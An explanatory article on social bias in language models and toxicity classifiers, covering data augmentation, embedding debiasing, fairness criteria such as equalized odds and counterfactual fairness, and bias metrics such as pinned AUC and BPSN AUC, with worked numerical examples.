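# Data augmentation and debiased embeddings for reducing social bias in language models

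## How language models learn associations about social groups

A language model is a computer system that predicts words from the words around them. It learns to do this from text that people wrote, and it picks up the associations in that text, including those between social groups and occupations, traits or insults. Systems that use such models can then systematically treat or portray some groups worse than others, which is known as social bias. Two kinds of remedy date from the 2010s. Data augmentation changes the text from which a model learns, for instance by adding sentences in which the doctor is a woman. Debiasing changes the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, so that they contain less information about a group.

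### Predicting the next word

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example. A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the system draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and repeats the process. The units are actually tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, but the difference rarely matters for the study of bias.

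A language model is trained to predict the next word in running text. It assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the training algorithm compares these with the word that came next. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine its output) to make that word more probable. Nobody has to label the text. A model can learn that roses, dahlias and peonies are all flowers from a sentence about being surrounded by them. Jurafsky and Martin point out that it might also learn to associate professors only with male pronouns from many sentences like "The professor said that he". The same procedure produces both associations, and nothing in it separates knowledge from prejudice. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, found that gender bias grew as training went on and prediction error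 fell.

People don't write about situations in proportion to how often they occur. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) calls this gap "reporting bias" and adds that the available texts mainly discuss and quote men. A model could therefore fit its training text perfectly and still misrepresent who does what.

The usual measure of fit is perplexity. If a text has $N$ words and the model assigns them probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ in order, its perplexity on that text is $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$. A model that gives every actual word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Here, perplexity is mostly useful for checking side effects. If a remedy for bias sharply raises perplexity on ordinary text, it has damaged the model's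 predictions in general.

### Words as vectors

A neural network computes with numbers, so it represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that is often several hundred long. Embeddings build on an observation by linguists in the 1950s that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. Someone who has never seen the word "ongchoi", but reads that it is delicious with garlic and good over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar sentences.

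The simplest embedding just counts neighbours. In counts from Wikipedia that Jurafsky and Martin give, "information" has "data" nearby 3,982 times and "pie" 5 times. For "digital" the figures are 1,683 and 5, and for "cherry" they are 8 and 442. If each row of counts is an arrow in space, then words with similar neighbours point in similar directions, and the standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

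$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

Here $v \cdot w$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $|v|$ is the length of the arrow $v$. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. With counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", the cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

Word2vec, a software package from 2013, learns shorter vectors by trial and error. It takes a word such as "apricot", moves its vector closer to those of words that occur nearby, such as "jam", and pushes it away from those of words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy". It treats gendered words like any others, so if the training text puts "engineer" near "he" more often than near "she", the vector for "engineer" will tend to end up closer to the one for "he". *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*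 (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a space in which male words lie closer to words about career, mathematics and science, and female words closer to words about family. Because the association is geometric, one can look for a direction in the space that encodes gender and try to remove it, which is the basic idea of a debiased embedding.

Word2vec embeddings are static, meaning that each word has the same vector in every sentence, so "mouse" the rodent and "mouse" the device share one. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and later large models produce contextual embeddings. They also start with one fixed vector per token, but their layers adjust each vector based on the context, so a word's vector differs from sentence to sentence. BERT learned by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides, while the models behind chatbots, such as GPT, Claude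 and Llama, use only the text that comes before a word to predict it.

A pair of sentences from Lu and colleagues, "The doctor ran because he is late" and the same sentence with "she", illustrates the difference between static and contextual embeddings. With static embeddings, "doctor" has the same vector in both sentences, so any bias towards men is in that vector and one can look for it there. In BERT, the two vectors for "doctor" differ because the pronoun later in the sentence affects them. In a left-to-right model, they are identical because the pronoun comes after "doctor", and the vectors only begin to differ at "he" or "she". Debiasing a contextual model therefore requires dealing with the vectors it computes for each sentence as well as the embedding table it starts from.

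### The doctor and the pronoun

Lu and colleagues wrote the doctor sentences to test coreference resolution, the task of grouping the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. A good system groups "the doctor" with "she" as readily as with "he". Neural systems typically score how likely each pair of expressions is to belong together, so one can compare the score for "doctor" and "he" with the score for "doctor" and "she". Two texts that differ only in the social group they mention form a matched pair, and any difference between their scores must come from the swapped word.

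The same method works on a language model. Lu and colleagues measured the natural logarithm of the probability of "doctor" after "He is a" and after "She is a", and got −9.72 and −9.77, which makes "doctor" about 5% more probable after "he". For "nurse" the values were −8.99 and −8.97, which makes it about 2% more probable after "she". These gaps are small, but they can't be explained by "he" being more common in the training text, because the pronoun is given and the model only has to predict the occupation.

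In other sentences, this bias can cause a mistake. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give the example "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming." The person screaming is presumably the farmer, who is the patient. A system that strongly associates farmers with men may link "she" to the nurse instead, but interpret the sentence correctly if the pronoun is "he."

### Where a remedy can act

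Researchers can intervene at four points: in the training text before training begins, during pre-training, during fine-tuning, and through prompting. Pre-training is the guessing game described above, run over billions of words that come mostly from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more specific collection. For models like BERT, as Jurafsky and Martin describe, this often means training on labelled examples until the model can classify text, such as positive and negative reviews. For chatbots, it includes instruction tuning, on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses, and later rounds that reward preferred or verifiably correct answers. Researchers call a model upstream before it is adapted to a task and downstream afterwards. In prompting, a user supplies text and the model continues it. Prompting does not change the model's weights,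 so its effects end with the conversation.

Data augmentation changes the text before pre-training or fine-tuning, and it has an effect only through the training that follows. Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each sentence with the group words swapped, so a sentence about a doctor who is late appears with both "she" and "he". Embedding debiasing changes the vectors, usually after they have been learned and before a system uses them for a task. Some systems freeze their embeddings while they learn the task, but others keep adjusting them. Lu and colleagues examined this difference, which matters because further training on the original text can put an association back.

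In practice, the choice may depend on who does the work. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues observe that a large company with its own data will train embeddings from scratch and can alter the text first, while a small company may download pretrained embeddings and can only alter those. Someone who has access to a model only through a chat window can do neither and can only use prompting.

The names for these stages vary. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) sorts remedies into pre-processing (which modifies the inputs), in-training, intra-processing (which modifies how a trained model runs) and post-processing (which modifies its outputs). *FairLangProc* (2025), which presents a Python package of such remedies, has three classes and treats intra-processing and post-processing as nearly the same. Augmentation is pre-processing in both schemes. Embedding debiasing is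 harder to classify. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call it post-processing because it works on finished vectors, but it happens before the training of the system that uses those vectors.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Much of the evidence about these remedies comes from classifiers that detect abusive comments. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that scored comments on Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity, meaning roughly rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score.

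The website turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and flagging or removing any comment that scores above it. Suppose that four harmless comments score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the last being "I am a gay man", and that two toxic comments score 0.6 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the site flags both toxic comments and one harmless one. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags, here one in four, or 25%. The false negative rate is the share of toxic texts that it misses, here zero. If the site raises the threshold to 0.8, it no longer flags the harmless comment, but it also misses one of the two toxic comments, so the false positive rate falls to zero and the false negative rate rises to 50%.

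Both rates depend on the threshold, so researchers also want a measure that doesn't. The most common is AUC, the "area under the curve", where the curve plots the share of toxic texts caught against the share of harmless texts flagged at every possible threshold. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, explain AUC more usefully as the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The six comments above make eight pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment. The toxic comment at 0.9 scores higher than all four harmless ones and the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. An AUC of 1 would mean that some threshold separates the two kinds perfectly. Borkan and colleagues prefer such measures partly because the choice of threshold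 can drastically change how much bias one finds, and partly because many sites set no threshold and use the scores to rank comments.

Whether false positives or false negatives do more harm depends on the application. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that when a system for identifying qualified job applicants produces more false negatives for women than for men, more women who are qualified lose out. In hate speech detection, both errors do harm, since false positives silence harmless speech and false negatives leave abuse in place. False positives can also affect the data used to train language models. Developers use toxicity classifiers to filter web text before pre-training, and according to Jurafsky and Martin, these classifiers often flag harmless text in minority dialects such as African American English, which removes it from the next model's training data.

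### Harms of portrayal and harms of allocation

The errors just described deprive people of a job or take down their posts. A model that always refers to a doctor as "he" causes a different kind of harm. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two in *Language (Technology) is Power*. Allocational harms arise when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between social groups, and representational harms when it portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Stereotypes are the most familiar representational harm.

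The distinction between representational and allocational harms is less clear than the definitions suggest. Blodgett and colleagues count a system's worse performance for some groups as a representational harm. Stańczak and Augenstein treat better performance on data about the majority gender as a sign of allocational harm, with coreference resolution as one example. The nurse and farmer examples can therefore be classified differently depending on the scheme used.

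Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that most never seriously examined what the word meant. Some papers called it racial bias when the vectors of names common among African Americans lay closer to those of unpleasant words. Others used the same term when a system rated the emotion in a sentence differently because of the name in it, or when a classifier scored tweets in African American English as more offensive. These behaviours may harm different people, for different reasons. Twenty-three of the papers gave only a vague motive or none. Thirty cited allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a technique that measured or reduced them.

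Work on embeddings, the largest group in the survey with 54 papers, was especially prone to this mismatch. Researchers typically argued that stereotypes in the vectors could lead to unfair hiring, but measured only the vectors. Similarly, a coreference system might fail to connect "she" with "the doctor" in the earlier example, a recruitment tool built on it might then miss that the applicant is a doctor, and she might never get an interview. This is plausible, but a gap in coreference scores does not show that any of the later steps happen. Blodgett and colleagues recommended that researchers state which behaviour they object to, whom it harms and why, and that they treat a demeaning portrayal as a harm in itself, whether or not anyone loses a job because of it.

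## What unintended bias is, and how it differs from unfairness

A toxicity classifier should give toxic comments higher scores than harmless ones. Dixon and colleagues call this a bias, because developers build every machine learning model to favour some inputs over others. But they did not intend their classifier to respond to the gender of the people a comment mentions, so if it does, that bias is unintended. Unintended bias therefore occurs when a model performs differently for different groups and its task does not require it to, so identifying it requires first specifying the task.

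### From groups of people to identity terms

Dixon and colleagues began with a definition from the wider literature, in which a model contains unintended bias if it performs better for some demographic groups than for others. A bank that knows its applicants' demographic groups can use this definition. But a website usually doesn't know the race, religion or sexual orientation of the people who write or read its comments, so Dixon and colleagues narrowed the definition twice.

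Their second definition compares comments about some groups with comments about others. Researchers can apply it without knowing anything about who wrote the comments, but it can miss bias against the writers. For example, a classifier that wrongly flags harmless comments in African American English could pass this test, since people write about all sorts of subjects in that dialect.

The third definition compares comments that contain particular identity terms, which are words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf" that name a social group. A simple search can find these comments, and Dixon and colleagues drew up a list of 51 such terms. The search misses "He and his husband adopted a daughter", which is about a gay couple but contains no identity term. It also picks up "black" and "white" when they are just colours. Dixon and colleagues measured bias only under this definition, so a model could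 do well on their tests and still be biased under the first two.

### One biased model, three uses

Dixon and colleagues distinguish unintended bias from "unfairness", by which they mean a harmful effect on society when someone applies the model, especially when it leads to different treatment of different people. They illustrate this with a toxicity model that gives comments containing "gay" a high score whether or not they are toxic.

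If a website removes every comment that scores above a threshold, people can hardly discuss any topic where the word "gay" would naturally come up, which is unfair to those who want to. If moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same bias is unfair to everyone else. With 30 comments waiting and a moderator approving ten an hour, the harmless comments with "gay" might appear within the first hour and the others up to two hours later. If the site publishes all 30 together once the moderator has finished, the order of review makes no difference and the bias may not affect the writers at all.

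The distinction is useful to developers, who often don't know how others will use their model. Dixon and colleagues hoped that reducing unintended bias would improve fairness across many applications. But their third case covers only when comments appear. If the site also showed writers their scores, a gay man would see that the model rates his description of himself as abusive, which would be a representational harm even if his comment appeared on time.

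### Equalized odds

"Performs better" is vague until someone chooses a measure. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a criterion called equalized odds. Let $Y = 1$ if a comment is toxic, $\hat{Y} = 1$ if the classifier flags it, and let $A$ be 0 or 1 depending on the group. The criterion requires

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = \Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

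For $y = 0$ this means equal false positive rates, and for $y = 1$ it means the classifier catches the same share of toxic comments in both groups. A perfect classifier always satisfies this condition, but it can violate demographic parity, an older criterion that requires the classifier to flag the same share of comments in each group. For example, if 10% of the comments about one group are toxic and 30% of those about another, a perfect classifier violates demographic parity.

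Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious" because it depends only on predictions, true labels and group membership. Anyone with those three columns of data can check it, even if the model is secret. But they can't tell from this data why the model flagged a comment, or whether the identity term contributed.

### Matched pairs and counterfactual fairness

A matched pair tests the effect of the identity term directly. Lu and colleagues, who borrowed the idea from causal testing, define the bias of a scoring function $s$ as its average difference over a set $D$ of matched pairs $(a, b)$:

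$$B_s(D) = \mathbb{E}_{(a,b) \in D}\,[\,s(a) - s(b)\,]$$

In Lu and colleagues' example with "He is a" and "She is a", the differences were 0.05 for "doctor" and −0.02 for "nurse". The plain average is 0.015, because the two stereotypes partly cancel. They therefore average the absolute values of each occupation's bias, which gives 0.035.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduces a related idea. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have had the same probability had that person belonged to another group. Checking this requires more than changing the person's recorded group, because group membership may have affected other facts about them.

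In one of their examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars then overcharges members of that race, even though it never considers race. In a simple linear model, the insurer can correct this by taking race into account along with the colour of the car.

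Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, use a much narrower version for text. They only swap identity terms, and do not ask how a person's life would have differed. If $\Phi(x)$ is the set of texts that such swaps produce from a text $x$, a classifier $f$ is counterfactually fair, up to a tolerance $\epsilon$, when

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every text } x \text{ and every } x' \text{ in } \Phi(x).$$

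Their ordinary toxicity classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02, so it fails for any tolerance below 0.96. The narrower version is easy to compute, but it can't handle pairs like "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where more than the identity term has to change.

A classifier can also give two sentences the same score and be wrong about both. Garg and colleagues trained another classifier after replacing every identity term on a list with the same placeholder. This classifier scored both sentences 0.61, which is fair by their definition. But with a threshold of 0.5, the site would now flag two harmless comments instead of one.

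### How the two criteria come apart

Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can satisfy equalized odds but completely fail counterfactual fairness, or the reverse. This can happen when people mention two groups in different contexts.

Suppose that harmless comments with the word "gay" mostly come from calm discussions, and harmless comments with "straight" mostly come from heated ones. A classifier scores the rest of the wording and then adds 0.3 if the comment contains "gay". The threshold for flagging a comment is 0.5.

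| Four harmless comments with | Scores as posted | Flagged | Scores after the swap | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 1 of 4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0 of 4 |
| "straight" | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 1 of 4 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 4 of 4 |

The false positive rate is 25% for both groups. If all toxic comments about both groups score 0.7, the classifier flags them all and equalized odds holds exactly. But the word "gay" adds 0.3 to the score in every matched pair, so a heated but harmless comment about straight people would always be flagged if it were about gay people instead.

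Removing the extra 0.3 makes all matched pairs score the same, so the classifier becomes counterfactually fair. But it no longer satisfies equalized odds. The harmless comments with "gay" now score at most 0.3, so their false positive rate falls to zero, while the rate for "straight" stays at 25%. The toxic comments with "gay" drop to 0.4, so the classifier misses all of them.

Which criterion fits better depends on the complaint. The matched pair suits a question about why a site removed one particular comment, while error rates suit a question about which group loses more harmless comments. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) showed that whether the two criteria coincide depends on how the data came about. For instance, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds when the labels influenced which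 examples entered the dataset, but to demographic parity when the problem is measurement error.

### When the swap changes the right answer

Lu's and Garg's definitions both assume that the correct output is the same for both texts in a pair, which is often false. For example, a language model should give "pregnant" a much higher probability after "She is" than after "He is", even though some trans men become pregnant. A model with no score bias here would be worse at predicting text. Lu and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only occupations, which people of any gender can have.

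A perfect toxicity classifier would score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first is a common insult. It would satisfy equalized odds, since it makes no errors, but fail the matched-pair test. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group. In a guide for users of its TensorFlow machine learning software, Google likewise tells developers to leave pejorative terms out of their swaps. Some slurs have no counterpart for the majority group. Others are acceptable when members of the group use them about themselves, so the correct score depends on who is speaking, which the text may not show.

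Swaps can also turn true statements into false ones. Islamic law forbids eating pork, but most Christian churches do not, so swapping the religion in a sentence about this ban can make it false. Swapping the gendered word in "Queen Elizabeth" produces "King Elizabeth", so Lu and colleagues don't swap gendered words that refer to someone with a proper name.

Garg and colleagues found that asymmetric pairs measurably worsen the detection of toxic comments. They trained a classifier with a penalty for score differences within matched pairs. Among test comments with identity terms, this classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier caught, and 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals. It also caught 20 that the ordinary classifier missed, none of which had asymmetric counterfactuals.

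### Difference awareness

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has gone too far in treating any distinction between groups as bias. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and classified 32 as "difference unaware", meaning they reward a model for treating all groups alike. They define "difference awareness" as the ability to treat groups differently where appropriate. For example, the US military draft has applied only to men.

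They built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four are descriptive, with factual answers, and cover religion by country, occupations, US law and asylum. For example, one question is whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews (it may). The other four are normative and cover harmful assumptions, offensive statements, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. Half the questions in each benchmark are answered correctly by distinguishing between two groups, and half by treating them alike.

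Let $A$ be the number of questions in the first half where the model picks the right group, and $W$ the number in the second half where it wrongly picks either group. The two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + W}.$$

A model that always answers "both the same" has a DiffAware score of 0. A model that always picks a group, and picks the correct group whenever there is one, has a DiffAware score of 1 but a CtxtAware score of 0.5. Random guessing scores 1/3 on both.

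In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores, but not higher DiffAware scores. Prompts that told three of the larger models to be unbiased lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation switched to saying that neither gender was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised DiffAware on the normative questions but generally lowered CtxtAware.

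Newer models still have this problem. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the four normative benchmarks, and follow-up prompts lowered the average DiffAware score in 33 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. For GPT-5.6 Luna on affirmative action, it fell from 77% to 25%. But one of the three prompts only repeated the question, and it also lowered this score, so the request to be unbiased can't explain the whole drop.

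Training may help more. In *DART* (2026), Pan, Liang and colleagues raised a small Llama model's accuracy on difference awareness from 39.0% to 68.8%. They had to add a separate repair step because the model's explanations for its answers could become more harmful as its accuracy improved.

The normative results depend on value judgements. In the affirmative action questions, for instance, the answer scored as correct favours more effort to recruit Black Americans into well-paid occupations where they are underrepresented. Someone who opposes affirmative action would score those answers differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that users choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose.

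### Restricting the definition

A defender of matched pairs can reply that the definition still holds if it is applied only where the group is irrelevant to the right answer. Garg and colleagues likewise recommend excluding asymmetric pairs from $\Phi(x)$. This restriction also fits the definition of unintended bias, which covers only differences that the task does not require. The two sides therefore largely agree in principle, and the difficulty is deciding which cases to exclude.

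Garg and colleagues applied their penalty only to harmless comments, because a harmless comment usually stays harmless after a swap, whereas a toxic one may be toxic only because of the group it attacks. There are exceptions, such as "black power" and "white power". More importantly, the training also affected the toxic comments they had excluded, where the average score difference within pairs fell from 0.241 to 0.029. With a stronger penalty, the model learned nearly parallel vectors for the identity terms, with an average cosine of 0.81 compared with 0.25 in the ordinary classifier, so it could hardly tell the groups apart in any comment.

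The choice of swaps also matters. Garg's tests exchange any identity term on the list for any other, so they compare "gay" with both "deaf" and "straight". Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, objects more generally to fairness research that treats different identities alike, because racism, sexism, ableism and ageism work differently and may need different measures and remedies.

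One could also let the model decide when the group is relevant. Zhang and colleagues believe that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They first asked each model whether group membership mattered to a question, then asked for the answer. On affirmative action, this raised GPT-5.6 Luna's DiffAware score from 77% to 90%. But the model judged the group relevant in 97% of the questions, when it was relevant in only half, and its accuracy over all questions fell from 60% to 52%. When the researchers told the model whether the group was relevant, accuracy rose to 86%. On harmful assumptions and offensive statements, telling the model this improved accuracy by less than four percentage points, so on those questions the model mostly had difficulty choosing the answer.

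## False positive bias: harmless text flagged because it mentions a group

Unintended bias can involve any kind of error. Dixon and colleagues called the kind that led to the high score for "I am a gay man" false positive bias. A classifier has this bias if it flags harmless text more often when the text mentions some groups than when it mentions others.

### How a word becomes evidence

Dixon and colleagues trained their toxicity classifier on 127,820 labelled Wikipedia comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, which came from the same source, about 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share holds generally, then 100,000 comments include 9,600 toxic ones, of which 288 contain "gay", and 500 comments with "gay" in total. The share of comments with the word that are toxic is therefore

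$$\Pr(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58,$$

or six times the share among comments in general. A model that knew nothing else about a comment would be right more often than not if it called every comment with "gay" toxic. The same calculation gives about 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "muslim" and 9% for "atheist", so the last word says almost nothing about toxicity. These are rough figures because the published frequencies are rounded.

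A classifier can flag harmless text for mentioning a group even if every training label is correct. The training data contained roughly 640 comments with "gay", of which perhaps 270 were harmless. The classifier was a neural network that could have learned to use context, but with so few harmless examples, ignoring context rarely caused errors in training. Length probably made the bias worse, because harmless sentences like "I am a gay man" are short, as toxic comments tend to be.

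The same pattern appears outside Wikipedia. Borkan and colleagues had people label 1.8 million comments from online forums for toxicity, and 450,000 of these for the groups they mention. Raters found 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that mention gay people, 21% of those that mention transgender people and 14% of those that mention women. The rate was also high, at 23%, for comments that mention heterosexual people.

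### Template sentences and equality differences

Ordinary comments make a poor test for false positive bias because harmless comments with a given identity term can be rare, and people mention different groups in different contexts. Dixon and colleagues therefore generated a test set of 77,000 phrases, half of them toxic, by inserting identity terms into templates. For example, "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless with any identity term, while "I hate all ___" is toxic. Phrases from the same template differ only in the identity term, so any difference in error rates comes from the terms. The method's weakness is that few real comments are this simple.

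To summarise the results, they measured how far each term's error rates are from the overall rates. Let $\text{FPR}$ and $\text{FNR}$ be the false positive and false negative rates on the whole test set, and $\text{FPR}_t$ and $\text{FNR}_t$ the rates on phrases with the term $t$. Then

$$\text{False positive equality difference} = \sum_{t} |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t|,$$

$$\text{False negative equality difference} = \sum_{t} |\text{FNR} - \text{FNR}_t|.$$

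Both are zero if the classifier satisfies equalized odds across the terms. Suppose a small test has three terms, each with ten harmless and ten toxic phrases.

| Term | Harmless phrases flagged | False positive rate | Toxic phrases missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0 of 10 | 0.0 |
| "deaf" | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |
| "Canadian" | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |
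| All | 9 of 30 | 0.3 | 3 of 30 | 0.1 |

The false positive equality difference is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the false negative equality difference is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. Most of the bias is in the false positives, and "gay" contributes half of the 0.6.

These sums grow with the number of terms, so one can't compare results from lists of different lengths. They also measure only variation across terms, so a useless classifier that flags everything scores a perfect zero on both. Finally, they depend on the threshold. For each model, Dixon and colleagues chose the threshold that made the false positive and false negative rates equal on ordinary comments, but a website might choose a very different one.

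### Pinned AUC

AUC, the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one, doesn't depend on a threshold. Dixon and colleagues used invented data to show that calculating AUC separately for each group can completely miss this bias. Their hypothetical model scores comments that contain "tall", "average" or "short", and gives much higher scores to those with "short", toxic or not. The AUC within each group is still 0.93, because adding the same amount to all of a group's scores doesn't change their order. The problem appears only when harmless comments about short people are compared with toxic comments about someone else. The AUC for all the comments together is 0.79, but this number doesn't show which group is responsible.

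Their solution was pinned AUC. For each term $t$, they take a sample of comments with the term and an equally large sample from the full set, merge the two and calculate the AUC of the result:

$$pD_t = s(D_t) + s(D), \qquad |s(D_t)| = |s(D)|, \qquad \text{pAUC}_t = \text{AUC}(pD_t).$$

Here $D_t$ is the set of comments containing the term, $D$ is the full set and $s$ draws a sample. Pinned AUC is 0.84 for both "tall" and "average" and 0.79 for "short", so the lower value identifies the group with the problem. Even for "tall" it is below 0.93, because half of the comments in that calculation come from the full set, which includes the overscored comments about short people.

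About a year later, the same team described a flaw in pinned AUC in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They tested the original version of the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for websites. On the template set, its pinned AUC for "gay" was 0.87. When they deleted a random half of the harmless phrases with "gay", the score rose to 0.91, as if the classifier had become less biased, even though it had not changed.

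Pinned AUC can understate false positive bias when a group has few harmless comments. It averages over pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment, each of which is either about the group or from the rest of the data (the background). False positive bias lowers the score mainly in pairs of a harmless comment about the group and a toxic one from the background, and these pairs make up less of the average when there are fewer harmless comments about the group. This doesn't matter on the template set as designed, where every term has equal numbers of toxic and harmless phrases. But real data is almost never balanced this way, and harmless comments are scarcest for the groups that false positive bias affects.

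### The metrics that replaced it

Borkan and colleagues proposed reporting the parts separately. Suppose the background has two harmless comments, scoring 0.10 and 0.40, and two toxic ones, scoring 0.50 and 0.75. The model adds 0.20 to the score of any comment that mentions one particular group, so that group's harmless comments score 0.30 and 0.60 and its toxic ones score 0.70 and 0.95.

| Metric | What it compares | Error it detects | Value here |
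|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and harmless comments about the group | The model can't tell them apart | 1 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Toxic background comments and harmless ones about the group | False positives for the group | 0.75 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Harmless background comments and toxic ones about the group | False negatives for the group | 1 |
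| Negative average equality gap | Harmless comments about the group and in the background | Harmless comments about the group score too high or too low | +0.25 |
| Positive average equality gap | Toxic comments about the group and in the background | Toxic comments about the group score too high or too low | +0.25 |

BPSN AUC is 0.75 because one of the four pairs is in the wrong order, with the harmless comment at 0.60 outscoring the toxic one at 0.50. So no threshold can classify all eight comments correctly. The average equality gap is the probability that a comment about the group scores higher than a background comment with the same label, minus one half. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and is zero when neither tends to score higher.

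The gaps can reveal score shifts too small to cause errors. In one simulation, the group's scores were higher throughout, but a single threshold still separated toxic from harmless comments almost perfectly. All three AUCs were at least 0.99, while both gaps were 0.42. Such a shift hardly affects a site that removes comments above a well-chosen threshold, but could affect one that ranks comments by score. In another simulation, the group's scores were more spread out but had the same average, and none of the five metrics revealed the difference.

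On the template set, the original Perspective classifier had a low BPSN AUC for "homosexual", "gay" and "lesbian", but its subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC were high for every term. So the classifier could tell toxic from harmless comments containing these three terms, but scored both too high. Harmless phrases containing "bisexual", "queer" and "black" also scored too high, but not higher than toxic ones. Real comments revealed more bias than the templates did, mostly against groups that people often attack online, such as black, gay and Jewish people. The raters who labelled the real comments could recognise indirect references to a group, like "same-sex marriage".

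### Dialect without identity terms

The way a text is written can also suggest its writer's social group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied tweets in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans, though not all use it and other people do too. At the time, Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

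"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" (2019) tested classifiers trained on two widely used collections of labelled tweets, estimating each tweet's dialect from its words. The first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For the second, the false positive rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. The second classifier also wrongly classified as harmless 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets labelled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English.

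Estimating dialect from words is risky here because the words that mark the dialect may be the same ones a classifier mistakes for abuse. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. Tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be classified as offensive as those by white people. This test doesn't rely on estimated dialect, but the tweets had no labels for offensiveness, so the difference shows bias only if both groups' tweets are about equally offensive on average. Sap and colleagues stated this assumption and noted that testing it would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

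Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets. The classifiers from all five labeled tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in standard American English.

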